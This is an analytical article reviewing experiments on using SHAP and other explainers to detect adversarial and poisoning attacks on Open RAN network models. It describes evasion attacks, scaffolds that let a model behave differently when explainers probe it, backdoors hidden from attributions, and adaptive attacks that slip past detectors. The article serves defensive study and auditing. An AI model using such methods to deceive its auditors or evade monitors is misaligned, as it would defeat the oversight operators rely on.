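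Güvenç Paltun and her co-authors ran the storm on OpenAirInterface, open-source software that acts as the phone, base station and core network. They changed the phone's code to make it misbehave. An agent in the base station sent measurements over the E2 interface to FlexRIC, an open-source near-real-time RIC, which passed them to the xApp. The five features describe the connection messages. One of them, R1, the number of confirmations divided by the number of requests, drops during a storm. The base station was blocked after about 157 milliseconds.

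The model in the xApp is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It trains only on normal traffic, so it rebuilds normal readings well and storm readings badly. The xApp reports an anomaly when the distance between the input and the rebuilt version is large. To evade detection, an attacker has to alter the storm readings until the autoencoder rebuilds them well.

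### The rule and the procedure

The proposed defence starts with the training data. The explainer computes the SHAP values of every training input, then the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the values for each feature *j*. A new input *x* with SHAP values *S*ⱼ(*x*) counts as normal if

μⱼ − λσⱼ ≤ *S*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ μⱼ + λσⱼ for every feature *j*.

An input counts as an attack if even one feature falls outside its range. The threshold λ sets the width of the range. The researchers suggest λ = 2 as an example, which covers about 95% of a feature's values if they are normally distributed. They overstate the novelty of using SHAP distributions from training data. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) had already compared SHAP values on training data with SHAP values on new data, though to detect shifts in whole datasets rather than single altered inputs.

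In the experiment, the team used kernel density estimation, which draws a smooth curve of how often each value occurs, instead of assuming a normal distribution. They then set a cut-off as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean, and flagged an input if its "distance" exceeded it. The description doesn't make clear whether this is the distance from the usual SHAP values or the autoencoder's own rebuilding distance. Because the procedure differs somewhat from the stated rule, the results don't show how well that rule works. The cut-off value isn't given, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess it.

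To alter the storm readings, the team used four methods:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes which direction of change in each feature hurts the model most, and takes one step of size ε that way.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated steps, and after each one moves the input back into the permitted range.
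- The Gaussian attack adds random noise and needs no knowledge of the model.

All four attacks reduced the detector's accuracy, more so as ε grew. FGSM did more damage than PGD, and PGD slightly more than BIM. The researchers take this as a sign that the autoencoder partly resists iterative attacks. However, the iterative methods may have been given too few or too small steps, because several well-chosen steps should do at least as much harm as one with the same budget. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) found the expected order on two other intrusion detectors, with PGD exposing more weakness than FGSM.

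### Rebuilding the counts

The detection results cover only BIM. The team compared SHAP with LIME and permutation importance in the same procedure, and with the undefended autoencoder. They published rates, but the counts follow from them. The undefended autoencoder flagged no inputs, altered or normal, and its accuracy was 0.7619, so 76.19% of the test inputs were normal. Permutation importance caught 0.4667 of the altered inputs and LIME caught 0.6667. These rates equal 7/15 and 10/15, so the number of altered inputs is probably a multiple of 15. With 15 or 30 altered inputs, no whole number of false alarms gives SHAP's reported precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) of 0.7627. With 45 altered inputs, 14 false alarms give 45/(45 + 14) = 0.7627. The smallest test set that matches every figure has 189 inputs, 45 of them altered.

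| Method | Altered inputs caught, of 45 | Normal inputs flagged, of 144 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 0.7619 |
| Permutation importance | 21 | 12 (8.3%) | 0.8095 |
| LIME | 30 | 17 (11.8%) | 0.8307 |
| SHAP | 45 | 14 (9.7%) | 0.9259 |

The test set could have had 189 inputs, or a multiple of that with the same proportions. If it had 189, catching 45 out of 45 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and 14 false alarms in 144 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6% to 16%.

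SHAP was clearly the best of the three methods at finding altered inputs. Permutation importance was a weak comparison, though, because it isn't meant for judging single inputs. The differences in false alarms are small enough to be due to chance.

### When attacks are rare

Almost a quarter of the test inputs were altered. In a working network the share would be far lower, so a higher proportion of alarms would be false. If an attacker altered 100 of every 100,000 inputs, a detector with the SHAP results above would catch all 100 but also flag 9.7% of the normal inputs, about 9,700. About 99 in 100 alarms would be false. If the xApp scored one input per second, a single cell would produce about 8,400 false alarms a day.

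Accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. If 1 input in 1,000 were altered, the SHAP detector would be right 90.3% of the time, while a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. For even half of the SHAP detector's alarms to be genuine, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%, nearly a hundred times lower than in the experiment.

The researchers want the defence to run without human involvement. When the detector flags an input, the system relabels it as "attack". This raised accuracy on the test data, but in ordinary traffic it would mislabel about a tenth of the normal inputs. If the network blocked devices based on that label, it would mostly block legitimate ones.

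The stated rule is prone to false alarms, because one feature out of range is enough to trigger it. A normally distributed feature has a 4.55% chance of falling outside two standard deviations. With five independent features, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9545⁵, or 20.8%, so a two-sigma rule would flag about a fifth of normal inputs. The false-alarm rate is much higher with more features, as the calculation for the 60-input interference classifier of Chiejina and colleagues shows.

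| Threshold λ | Normal inputs flagged, 5 features | Normal inputs flagged, 60 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.4% |

Real features are not independent. R1 falls whenever confirmations become scarcer relative to requests, so related features tend to leave their ranges together, and the true share would be smaller than in the table. If all five features always moved together, it would be 4.55%. The measured 9.7% lies between the two extremes. Raising λ reduces false alarms but also lets more altered inputs through. The study reports only one setting, so it is unclear whether a stricter one would still have caught all 45.

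### What the design leaves out

The network's only device was malicious. The researchers state that they trained the autoencoder on normal traffic, but without benign devices this traffic cannot have come from real connections in the same run. Nguyen and colleagues, who also had only a malicious device, simulated background traffic by periodically adding 0 to 3 messages to the xApp's counters. This traffic is far more regular than that of a cell at a railway station. The false alarms that matter most to an operator would come from busy periods, when many benign phones fail to connect at once, but the SHAP detector was never trained or tested on such a period.

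The attack methods also assume that each of the five features can be changed independently. A phone cannot do this, because it only sends messages and the base station counts them. Someone who can overwrite the stored readings could, but the altered values might contradict each other. If the features include both the message counts and R1, and BIM shifts each of them separately, R1 will no longer equal the ratio of the counts, and recalculating that ratio would expose the tampering.

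The most important gap is that the team compared SHAP with other explanation methods but not with a test on the raw readings. That test would apply the same density estimate and cut-off to the five readings themselves, without the explainer. If it caught all 45 altered inputs with no more than 14 false alarms, the explainer would have added nothing to detection. If it missed some that SHAP caught, the attributions would hold useful information about how the model uses its inputs.

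There is a case in which the two must agree. Mougan and colleagues point out that in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is

φᵢ = *a*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ is the model's weight for the feature and μᵢ is the feature's mean. The standard deviation of φᵢ is then |*a*ᵢ|σᵢ, where σᵢ is that of the feature. Dividing one by the other cancels the weight, so the SHAP value lies exactly as many standard deviations from its mean as the reading does from its own. A two-sigma rule on the attributions and a two-sigma rule on the readings flag the same inputs.

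An autoencoder isn't linear, so SHAP could do better there, as Mougan and colleagues illustrated with a tree model. They drew 50,000 pairs of values with no correlation and 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2. Each value on its own had the same distribution in both sets. They trained the model to predict the product of the two values, then compared the sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for a change of distribution. The test found no significant difference in either input (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but it gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for the SHAP values.

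The comparison is a little unfair to the raw inputs, because a correlation test would also have easily detected a change from 0 to 0.2 in 50,000 pairs. The example shows that attributions can reveal a joint change to a tester who looks at one feature at a time, which is useful when there are dozens of features and nobody knows which pairs to check. However, the example concerns whole datasets, whereas an alarm inside the control loop has to judge single inputs.

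Attributions could also prevent many false alarms in a network whose traffic changes constantly. A feature that the model ignores has a SHAP value of zero, so a change in it would set off a test on the raw readings but not a test on the attributions. The advantage would be small with five features that the researchers chose because they matter for storms.

Raw readings are enough to detect the storm itself. Nguyen and colleagues used no learned model. They monitored the number of requests, the ratio R1, and a second ratio, R2, which is confirmations divided by the base station's replies. In a crowd, R1 falls but R2 stays near 1, because phones that get a reply do confirm. In a storm, both fall towards 0. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 for each ratio, their xApp detected the storm after about 90 milliseconds on average over 20 runs, about 60 milliseconds before the base station filled up, and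 it correctly identified a crowd. They did not test it on falsified readings, and an attacker who could overwrite R2 would presumably fool it. Still, the detector is simple and an engineer can check its two ratios by hand, so an explainable autoencoder ought to outperform it in at least one respect.

### Intrusion detectors on recorded traffic

Two of the three Ericsson researchers had tried the approach earlier, in *Introspective Intrusion Detection System Through Explainable AI* (2024). That paper dealt with denial-of-service traffic combined with evasion attacks on the detector, and compared explanations of the traffic with the detector's decisions. The researchers later wrote that the method needed many features, so the 2025 study tried to use only five.

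The best detection figures come from devices such as cameras and smart plugs, not radio networks. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) used a public recording of traffic from 105 devices to train a neural network that classifies traffic as benign or malicious from 39 features. They then trained an autoencoder on the SHAP values of clean inputs rather than on the traffic itself. An input counts as altered if the autoencoder's error in reconstructing its SHAP values exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on clean data.

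They tested it against FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that flips the output. They compared it with an autoencoder hardened by adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data.

| | SHAP fingerprints | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs flagged, of 10,000 | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM inputs missed, of 10,000 | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD inputs missed, of 10,000 | 0 | 790 |
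| DeepFool inputs missed, of 10,000 | 96 | 3,351 |

The false-alarm rate of 0.45% is less than a twentieth of the rate in the storm study. If 1 input in 1,000 were altered, about 82 of every 100 alarms would still be false, which an operator might be able to tolerate if a further check followed.

The 0.45% figure may not apply to ordinary benign traffic, which makes up most of what a network carries and may have quite different SHAP values. The paper's formula computes the fingerprints only from malicious traffic, and the 10,000 clean test inputs may also have been unaltered malicious traffic. The published SHAP values under FGSM and DeepFool are identical to every digit for all 39 features. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce identical values, so one column is probably a copy of the other, although the detection counts for the two attacks differ.

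Sharma and colleagues argue that altered inputs look similar to clean ones but distort the model's internal reasoning. Their feature rankings suggest a simpler explanation: the attacks may have given protocol indicators impossible values, which are easy to spot without an explainer. The time between packets rose from 33rd to 2nd in importance under FGSM, and the indicator for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, rose from 37th to 10th under PGD. Gradient methods slightly change every feature, including indicators that are nearly always zero in real traffic. This explanation is a guess, because neither this study nor the storm study includes an autoencoder trained on the raw features for comparison.

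### Alarms that need to know the right answer

Some experiments give the detector information that an operator would not have. Maseno and colleagues tested two recurrent neural networks, which process traffic as a sequence, on ten classes of traffic. FGSM cut the accuracy of one from 96% to 61% and of the other from 96% to 51%. Their two warning signs were how far the SHAP values moved and how many of the most important features stayed the same. Both signs compare an altered input with its original. An operator of a live network has only the altered version and would have to compare it with typical traffic, which is a looser comparison. Even with the originals, the signal was "informative, though not perfectly separable" at a larger scale. A small model trained on the two signs did better than a fixed threshold. The team recommends explanation drift as an auxiliary signal, which seems about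 right.

In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a model that recognises which of 11 types of encoding a transmitter has used for its signal. For each of the 128 points in an input, they used a gradient-based approximation of the Shapley value to compute how much that point supported the correct answer. For clean signals, most points had positive values. As a PGD attack grew stronger, the values fell and more of them became negative.

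Dong and colleagues did not use these SHAP values as an alarm. The values show support for the *correct* answer, and a receiver that knew the correct answer would not need the model, so they accept that SHAP analysis of live signals is impractical. Their alarm is a separate neural network that reads the raw signal. It recognises about 97% of clean signals as clean and detects nearly all PGD attacks of medium or high strength, but does less well against a more sophisticated attack that searches for the smallest effective change.

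After the alarm, the transmitter sends 330 signals of known type, and the receiver uses SHAP to compute which points do the most damage on average. The system removes those points from the unknown signals and retrains the classifier on attacked signals with the same points missing. At the highest attack strength, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points under FGSM, 51 under BIM and 34 under PGD, compared with the undefended model. Part of the gain must come from the retraining, which is itself a known defence. The method also assumes that the attacker treats known and unknown signals alike, but an attacker who could recognise the known signals would leave them alone.

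For an operator, using SHAP to locate damage after an alarm is more promising than using it to raise the alarm. A base station already exchanges reference signals whose content both sides know, which could be used to detect the damage, and there is more time to locate damage after an alarm than to raise one.

### Poisoned training data

All of these attacks happen while the model is in use. An early experiment at University College Dublin, reported in *From Opacity to Clarity* (2023), also covered tampering with training data. Sandeepa, Senevirathna and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise the type of activity in network traffic. They used 279 training examples and 103 test examples with 22 features each, so their numbers are rough.

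An FGSM attack lowered the neural network's accuracy from 96% to 71%. The same altered inputs also lowered the accuracy of two tree-based models that the attacker had not targeted, one from 94% to 72% and the other from 94% to 54%. The attack changed the neural network's SHAP values for two transport protocols, UDP and TCP. Averaged over the test set, the importance of UDP fell by about 16%, while that of TCP nearly doubled, making it the most important feature.

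Whether SHAP values revealed poisoning depended on the method. When the attacker randomly changed the labels of half the training data, the most important features differed markedly from those of the clean model. When the attacker instead added examples from a generative network, a model that learns to imitate real data, the SHAP values stayed close to the originals. The added examples resembled the real ones, and accuracy hardly changed either. Sandeepa and colleagues conclude that the more an attack harms the model, the easier it is to see in the SHAP values.

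This weakens the case for using attributions to detect quiet tampering. An operator would notice a large loss of accuracy without them. Operators need an additional alarm for attacks that do little harm most of the time, such as a backdoor before its trigger appears. The comparison also needs a clean version of the model as a reference, which an operator never has if the vendor poisoned the xApp before selling it. Sandeepa and colleagues compared the charts by eye and left a numerical test for later work.

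### Attributions as control signals

So far, a person or a detector has looked at the attributions and decided whether something is wrong. In September 2026, *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a larger role for attributions, as signals that other software reads and acts on. The paper is by members of ROBUST-6G, including Güvenç Paltun. This European project also helped fund the storm study.

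If an intrusion detector outputs only "attack", the network can only block or not block. If the detector also lists the features that contributed most, an xApp or rApp could choose a narrower response. For example, it could treat an alarm based on values reported by a phone differently from one based on the operator's own measurements, since a phone's owner can falsify the reported values. An operator that receives an alarm from a partner could check the listed features against its own model before acting. A person would review attributions that match no known threat. Attribution scores could also help engineers remove inputs that contribute little, which makes the model smaller and leaves an attacker fewer readings to tamper with.

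Perin and colleagues add that an attribution does not show how reliable the output is, so each attribution should come with a calibrated measure of confidence. They also warn that software that acts on explanations makes the explainer a target for attackers. They have not built or tested such a system.

Their most specific suggestion concerns drift, the gradual change that makes a model trained on past traffic go out of date. They propose tracking the distribution of attributions over a sliding window of traffic and reporting when it moves too far from a stable baseline. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a similar commercial service, which compares the ranking of features by attribution in live data with the ranking in the training data. A change in the ranking may be an early sign of falling accuracy when nobody has checked the model's outputs against the truth. A score of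 1 means that the ranking has not changed.

Perin and colleagues also suggest, as a hypothesis that deserves investigation, that this may work earlier and more reliably than tests on the raw inputs, especially when the input statistics stay the same but the relationship the model has learned no longer holds. Taken strictly, the hypothesis can't be true, because the attributions depend only on the model, the input and the background data. If the model and the background data stay the same and the inputs occur in the same combinations as often as before, the attributions will have the same distribution as before, whatever has changed in the world. A pattern of readings that used to be harmless might now mean an attack, but the model would still treat it as harmless, with the same attributions.

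A weaker form of the hypothesis can still hold. Combinations of readings may change while each reading keeps its own distribution, as in the example with the product of two values, and a monitor that checks one feature at a time can detect this from the attributions. Whether it would do so earlier than a test on combinations of raw readings is an open question. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, treats the link between a shift in attributions and a loss of performance as a separate research question.

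Drift monitoring also has different requirements from attack detection. Averaging over a window of thousands of inputs reduces the false alarms that a detector of single inputs raises, so it could clearly reveal a long campaign of false reports. But an attacker who alters 1 reading in 1,000 would barely move the average. The proposed response to drift is to retrain the model. If a rogue cell's false reports caused the shift and retraining starts automatically, the new model will learn to treat those reports as normal.

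## Experiments in which the explanation itself is attacked

The experiments with attribution alarms assume that the attacker targets only the model, but an attacker can also manipulate the explainer. The incentive to do so grows as operators rely more on explanations to approve a vendor's xApp, trace a fault or trigger an automatic response.

Perin and colleagues list three ways to attack an explanation: manipulated inputs, models that give harmless-looking explanations, and backdoors that also fool the explainer. An attacker could also poison the data used to set an alarm's baseline for normal attributions.

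### Four ways to mislead an explainer

An attacker can craft an input that changes the attributions but not the output. For example, the storm detector with two readings computes its score as 0.1 + 0.4*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.2*ab*. If this formula also holds for readings above 1, an attacker can lower A from 1 to 0.5 and raise B from 1 to 2. The score stays at 0.9, but the ranking of the two readings by attribution reverses.

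| | A | B | Score | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readings | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Altered readings | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both rows of SHAP values correctly describe how the model used its inputs, but an operator looking for the source of the storm would now start with the wrong reading.

In fairwashing, the model itself is built so that an explainer shows harmless reasons for its outputs, while the model actually relies on other ones. In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon adjusted the parameters of image classifiers so that the maps of important pixels became misleading, while accuracy stayed the same. Another form, called scaffolding, adds a deceptive layer around the model.

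A backdoored model usually depends so heavily on the trigger that an explainer gives the trigger a very high attribution, which helps expose the backdoor. An attacker who controls the training can try to prevent this, so that the explainer attributes the model's misbehavior to harmless-looking features instead.

An attacker can also poison the reference data without changing the model or the explainer. Sharma and colleagues' alarm flags an input if its error exceeds the 99th percentile of errors on clean data. If an attacker supplied 2% of that supposedly clean data, and those inputs had the largest errors, the threshold would fall in the middle of the attacker's errors, and about half of the attacker's later inputs would pass. This could not happen in their experiment because the recording was labelled, but an operator who collects reference data from a live network has no such labels.

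### A scaffold inside an intrusion detector

SHAP and LIME run the model on synthetic inputs, many of which would never occur in a network. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves differently on such inputs, so that the explanations misrepresent how it treats real ones.

Their scaffold has three parts: a classifier that recognises synthetic inputs, a malicious model and a harmless one. Inputs that look real go to the malicious model, and inputs that look synthetic go to the harmless one. The network therefore runs on the malicious model, while the explainer mostly describes the harmless one.

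*Deceiving Post-Hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection* (2024), by Senevirathna, Siniarski and colleagues at University College Dublin, applies the method to an intrusion detector. In their scenario, the detector's builder wants it to hold back a competitor's service and favour affiliated ones. Auditors, regulators and the operator's own staff check the detector with SHAP or LIME and see nothing wrong. An operator that buys an xApp from a vendor with its own interests is in a similar position.

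The malicious part makes the detector give the output the attacker wants whenever a chosen feature is above zero. The design also includes an accurate model, presumably to keep the detector useful on other traffic. To choose the feature, the team computed SHAP and LIME attributions for several models, including a random forest, and gave more weight to the models that performed better. They then proposed keeping only the features that are easy to change in practice, but left testing this step for later.

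They tested the attack on NSL-KDD, a public benchmark of labelled network connections, and then simulated it on 5G network data. In their example, the attack shifts attribution from the "service" feature, which records the type of network service a connection uses, to an unrelated feature. According to the abstract, the attack also succeeded on the 5G data.

NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset and represents modern traffic poorly, but its age does not affect the attack, which depends only on whether the scaffold can tell real inputs from synthetic ones. KPMs might make this easier because they are strongly correlated. For example, a record that combines an excellent signal from one moment with a high error rate from another is easy to recognise as artificial. The synthetic inputs would be harder to spot if the explainer used the conditional approach, which keeps the filled-in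 readings consistent with the known ones.

### How an auditor can find the switch

The Dublin team's audit needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor runs the model on real data, then on perturbed data like the data an explainer would generate, and compares the two distributions of outputs. A model that switches behaviour should produce a large difference. A poster that Senevirathna and colleagues made while the paper was under review calls the measure the "Halligan distance", which is probably a misspelling of the Hellinger distance:

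H = √(1 − Σ √(*p*ₖ*q*ₖ))

Here *p*ₖ is the share of real inputs that get output *k*, *q*ₖ is the corresponding share of perturbed inputs, and the sum runs over all outputs. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 20% of real inputs and 60% of perturbed ones, which gives a distance H of 0.30. An unaffected detector might also react to strange inputs, raising an alarm on 20% of the real ones and 35% of the perturbed ones, which gives 0.12. The auditor has to choose a threshold between these values above which a detector is considered suspicious. The poster plots how the distance varies with the size of the perturbations, and lists a method for setting the threshold as future work. The abstract of the published paper reports that the audit identifies an affected model with "extremely high confidence".

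The comparison ignores why a model raises alarms. If the harmless model raised alarms on 20% of perturbed inputs, but for different reasons from the malicious one, H would be 0 and the audit would find nothing.

Carmichael and Scheirer had already proposed a finer comparison in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), for an auditor who can only query the model, as an operator would with a closed xApp. For each input, their detector compares the model's output with its outputs on the most similar known inputs. It then compares how often the outputs look out of place on real and on synthetic data, which could reveal a switch even when the overall alarm rates match. The auditor can also repair an explanation by discarding the synthetic inputs whose outputs look out of place and computing the attributions from the rest.

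Both audits look for a switch between two behaviours. The backdoor in *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) has no such switch because it is hidden in the neural network's own parameters. On four public tabular datasets on credit, fraud and crime, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, the trigger's attribution stayed below 0.02, and the measure used in Carmichael and Scheirer's audit was close to zero. In the fraud example, integrated gradients gave the trigger of an ordinary backdoor an attribution of 0.41. In the hidden version, the trigger's attribution fell to 0.00 and shifted to two harmless features. The auditor had full access to the model's weights, so a vendor opening its xApp for inspection would not prove that it has no backdoor.

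Although the attack hides the trigger from the attributions, the trigger still changes the output. If an operator replaced the trigger with a typical value and ran the model again, the output would change back. This check needs an input that contains the trigger, so it helps after a suspicious decision but not when the operator first approves an xApp.

The fraud trigger also included a payment five standard deviations above the average, which a range check on the raw data would catch. A more careful attacker could choose a subtler value. None of the four datasets comes from a network.

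### An attacker who knows about the alarm

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against a detector of altered inputs, it looks for a small change *δ* that meets two conditions at once:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *s*(*x* + *δ*) ≤ τ

The first condition is the usual goal of an evasion attack. In the second, *s* is the alarm's suspicion score and τ is its threshold, so the altered input must also avoid triggering the alarm.

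Neither of the two main tests of attribution alarms included an attacker who also targeted the explanations. Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the intrusion detector's architecture and parameters, but all three of their attack methods target only the detector. The attacks in the signalling-storm study likewise targeted only the autoencoder. It is odd to assume that an attacker with full knowledge of the model knows nothing about the alarm, particularly if both run on the same RIC.

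Earlier work on image recognition gives good reason to doubt the results of such tests. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors of altered images with attacks designed for each one. One of the ten relied on kernel density estimation, which the storm study also uses. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences, many of which their creators had already put through what they considered adaptive tests. Weak tests contributed to these failures as much as weak defences did, because a defence that withstands one attack may still fail against a better-chosen one.

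*VectorSmuggle* (2026) studies attackers who hide stolen data in the numerical vectors that search systems use to represent documents. It tests two standard detectors that learn what normal vectors look like and flag those that deviate, as an attribution alarm does with SHAP values. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random altered vector as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

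One of the detectors, a one-class support vector machine, had an AUC of 1.000 against random noise of a given size. An attacker who knew that detector made changes of the same size that lowered the AUC of both detectors to 0, meaning that every altered vector looked more normal than the clean ones. These changes hardly affected the vectors' direction. *VectorSmuggle* concludes that such detectors can deter casual attackers but should not be relied on as a security control.

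Sharma and colleagues report AUCs of at least 0.9986 against attackers who ignore the alarm. That figure corresponds to the 1.000 in the noise test, and could fall a long way or very little against attackers who try to evade the alarm. SHAP values may be harder to control than raw vectors, because changing one reading can change every attribution, and the attacker must also fool the intrusion detector. Meeting both conditions would probably lengthen the computation, and a time limit already hampered Gajjar and colleagues' attacker.

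Researchers have tested attacks on the explanations that analysts read. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (2025) tried six attack procedures against SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients in four security tasks, including intrusion detection, and found them effective enough to call for urgent attention. If an attacker can steer attributions to mislead an analyst, it is plausible that they could also steer them into the range an alarm treats as normal. Whether they could do so within a small budget and on correlated KPMs still has to be tested.

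### Combined explainers and guaranteed detection

One defence is to use more than one explainer. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the original scaffolding experiment, which used COMPAS, a set of US court records for predicting reoffending. They then combined LIME and SHAP in several ways and tested the combinations on classifiers of varying quality. Some combinations revealed the hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. This is probably because LIME and SHAP generate different synthetic inputs, so a scaffold that recognises one set may miss some of the other. An attacker who expects the combination could train the scaffold on both sets.

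*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead gives a mathematical guarantee that, if an attacker alters at most *T* features, at least a certain number of the altered features will be among the *e* features with the highest scores. The guarantee applies to models that classify the input separately from each of many random groups of features and output the majority vote.

An altered reading can change only the votes of groups that contain it. Suppose the interference classifier votes on groups of 4 of its 60 inputs, and 60% of the groups vote "interference" and 40% "no interference". To reverse the result, an attacker has to change the votes of more than 10% of the groups. A single reading appears in only 6.7% of them, so altering one is not enough. Two readings together appear in 13% of the groups, so altering both could be enough, but only if most of those groups switched to the false output. The two readings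 would then get high scores for that output, and the attacker could not prevent it.

This is the strongest of the replies, because it holds against any attacker who stays within the limit, including one who knows the method. But the limit is a serious restriction for radio networks, because gradient methods such as those in the storm study usually alter every reading slightly, and a guarantee for two altered readings does not cover that. The guarantee is better suited to an attacker who can falsify only a few database entries. The operator would also need a model that votes in this way, which a vendor's ready-made neural network does not.

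### Access to the explainer and the tampering hypothesis

Perin and colleagues argue that an explainer needs the same protection as the detector it explains, including access control, which they propose as a requirement but do not test. Limiting who can query the explainer would make it harder for an outsider or a malicious xApp to learn which readings matter. It would not stop a vendor who built the scaffold into the model before selling it, because SHAP and LIME are public and the scaffold can learn to recognise their synthetic inputs without any queries to the operator's explainer. Strict limits could also harm the defence if they kept out independent auditors.

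The paper also hypothesizes that tampering with the explainer shifts the distribution of attributions in ways that benign traffic does not, so an operator who monitors that distribution may be able to detect the manipulation. It adds that researchers must first define a trustworthy baseline and realistic models of tampering.

Detection depends heavily on the baseline. If a vendor delivers an xApp with a scaffold already in place, the operator will record its false attributions as normal, and nothing will shift later. A backdoor that fools the explainer produces ordinary attributions until the trigger appears, and possibly after it appears too. Kumar and Kasyap's result is therefore a problem for the hypothesis, although shifting credit to harmless features might leave a trace in the distribution of attributions.

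The hypothesis is more promising if someone tampers with a model or explainer that was sound when the operator recorded the baseline. For example, if a compromised update adds a scaffold to an interference classifier, the attributions might suddenly shift from the error rate to the bitrate. But Caraker and colleagues showed that legitimate retraining can cause the same kind of shift. A useful experiment would compare shifts from many legitimate updates with those from tampered ones and report how often a monitor confuses them.

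### What an explanation gives away

Even a correct explanation can help an attacker. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that explanations can reveal a model's architecture or training data. It cites an attack that used SHAP to evade a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked devices). *XAI-driven adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* describes a method that identifies the features that most influence a detector and alters them in real traffic. The Dublin team similarly used attributions to choose a feature for its scaffold.

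SHAP values can reveal a linear model in far fewer queries than its outputs alone. If the features are independent, each SHAP value is the model's weight for the feature times the reading's distance from the feature's mean. An attacker can therefore find the weight by dividing the difference between two SHAP values for the same feature by the difference between the two readings. For a linear model with 60 inputs, this takes two queries, compared with 61 well-chosen queries for an attacker who sees only outputs. A neural network would not be revealed so completely, but each explanation still gives the attacker up to 60 numbers, compared with one from the output.

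This matters for Perin and colleagues' plan to let operators use attributions to check each other's alarms. If the recipient is the partner with the rogue cell, it can learn from the attributions which false readings led to its detection. The sender could name only the top features and leave out the scores, which would reveal less but also give the recipient less to check.

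## Experiments on controllers that learn by trial and error

Most of the models in the experiments so far label their input, as an intrusion detector does. An xApp that controls the network is harder to explain, because each action it takes changes the readings it receives next. Many such xApps use deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which a neural network, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour those that bring higher rewards.

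### From 90 readings to one action

Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLORA*, studied an xApp that divides a base station's capacity among three slices. A slice is a part of the network with its own share of capacity and its own targets. One slice serves fast mobile broadband, one serves large numbers of simple devices such as sensors, and one carries urgent traffic that must arrive with little delay. The control loop has four steps:

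1. The xApp receives ten measurements of three KPMs for each slice: the bitrate, the number of packets sent, and the amount of data waiting in the buffer. That makes 90 numbers.
2. An autoencoder compresses the 90 numbers into 9.
3. From these 9 numbers, the agent chooses how many resource blocks (units of radio capacity) each slice gets, and which of three scheduling rules shares them among the slice's phones. One of the rules simply lets the phones take turns.
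4. The base station applies the choice, and the next measurements determine the reward.

The reward is a weighted sum of the broadband slice's bitrate, the sensor slice's packets and the urgent slice's buffer. The buffer has a negative weight because waiting data means delay. The researchers used two agents, one that prioritizes broadband and one that prioritizes urgent traffic.

Fiandrino and colleagues tried SHAP on both agents. It identified precisely which of the 9 compressed numbers mattered for each action, but an operator who learns that the fourth number favoured a certain scheduling rule still doesn't know which KPM was responsible. In principle, SHAP could treat the autoencoder and the agent as one model and score the 90 readings directly. But it already took hours with 9 inputs, and 90 inputs form 2⁸¹ times as many sets.

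Time is a harder problem. The agent learns to maximise not the next reward but the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 decisions later still counts for 37% of its value. This xApp decides every 250 milliseconds, so 100 decisions take 25 seconds. An attribution shows which current inputs led to the action, but not which later effects made the agent learn to respond that way.

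Decision trees, which are simpler models, did not help either. The researchers trained them to predict the agents' actions from the compressed inputs, but the trees were right only 19% to 59% of the time, depending on the agent and the traffic.

### A graph of actions and what followed them

EXPLORA uses what happens after each action instead of the compressed inputs. It builds a graph in which each node is an action, such as a particular split of resource blocks combined with a set of scheduling rules. Each node stores the distribution of every KPM in every slice after the agent took that action. An arrow runs from one action to another if the agent took the second directly after the first.

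EXPLORA then sorts the arrows into four classes, depending on whether the agent repeated its action, changed only the scheduling, changed only the resource blocks, or changed both. For each arrow it computes how much the KPMs shifted, and a small decision tree learns which shifts go with which class. Engineers can read this tree as a summary of the agent's behavior.

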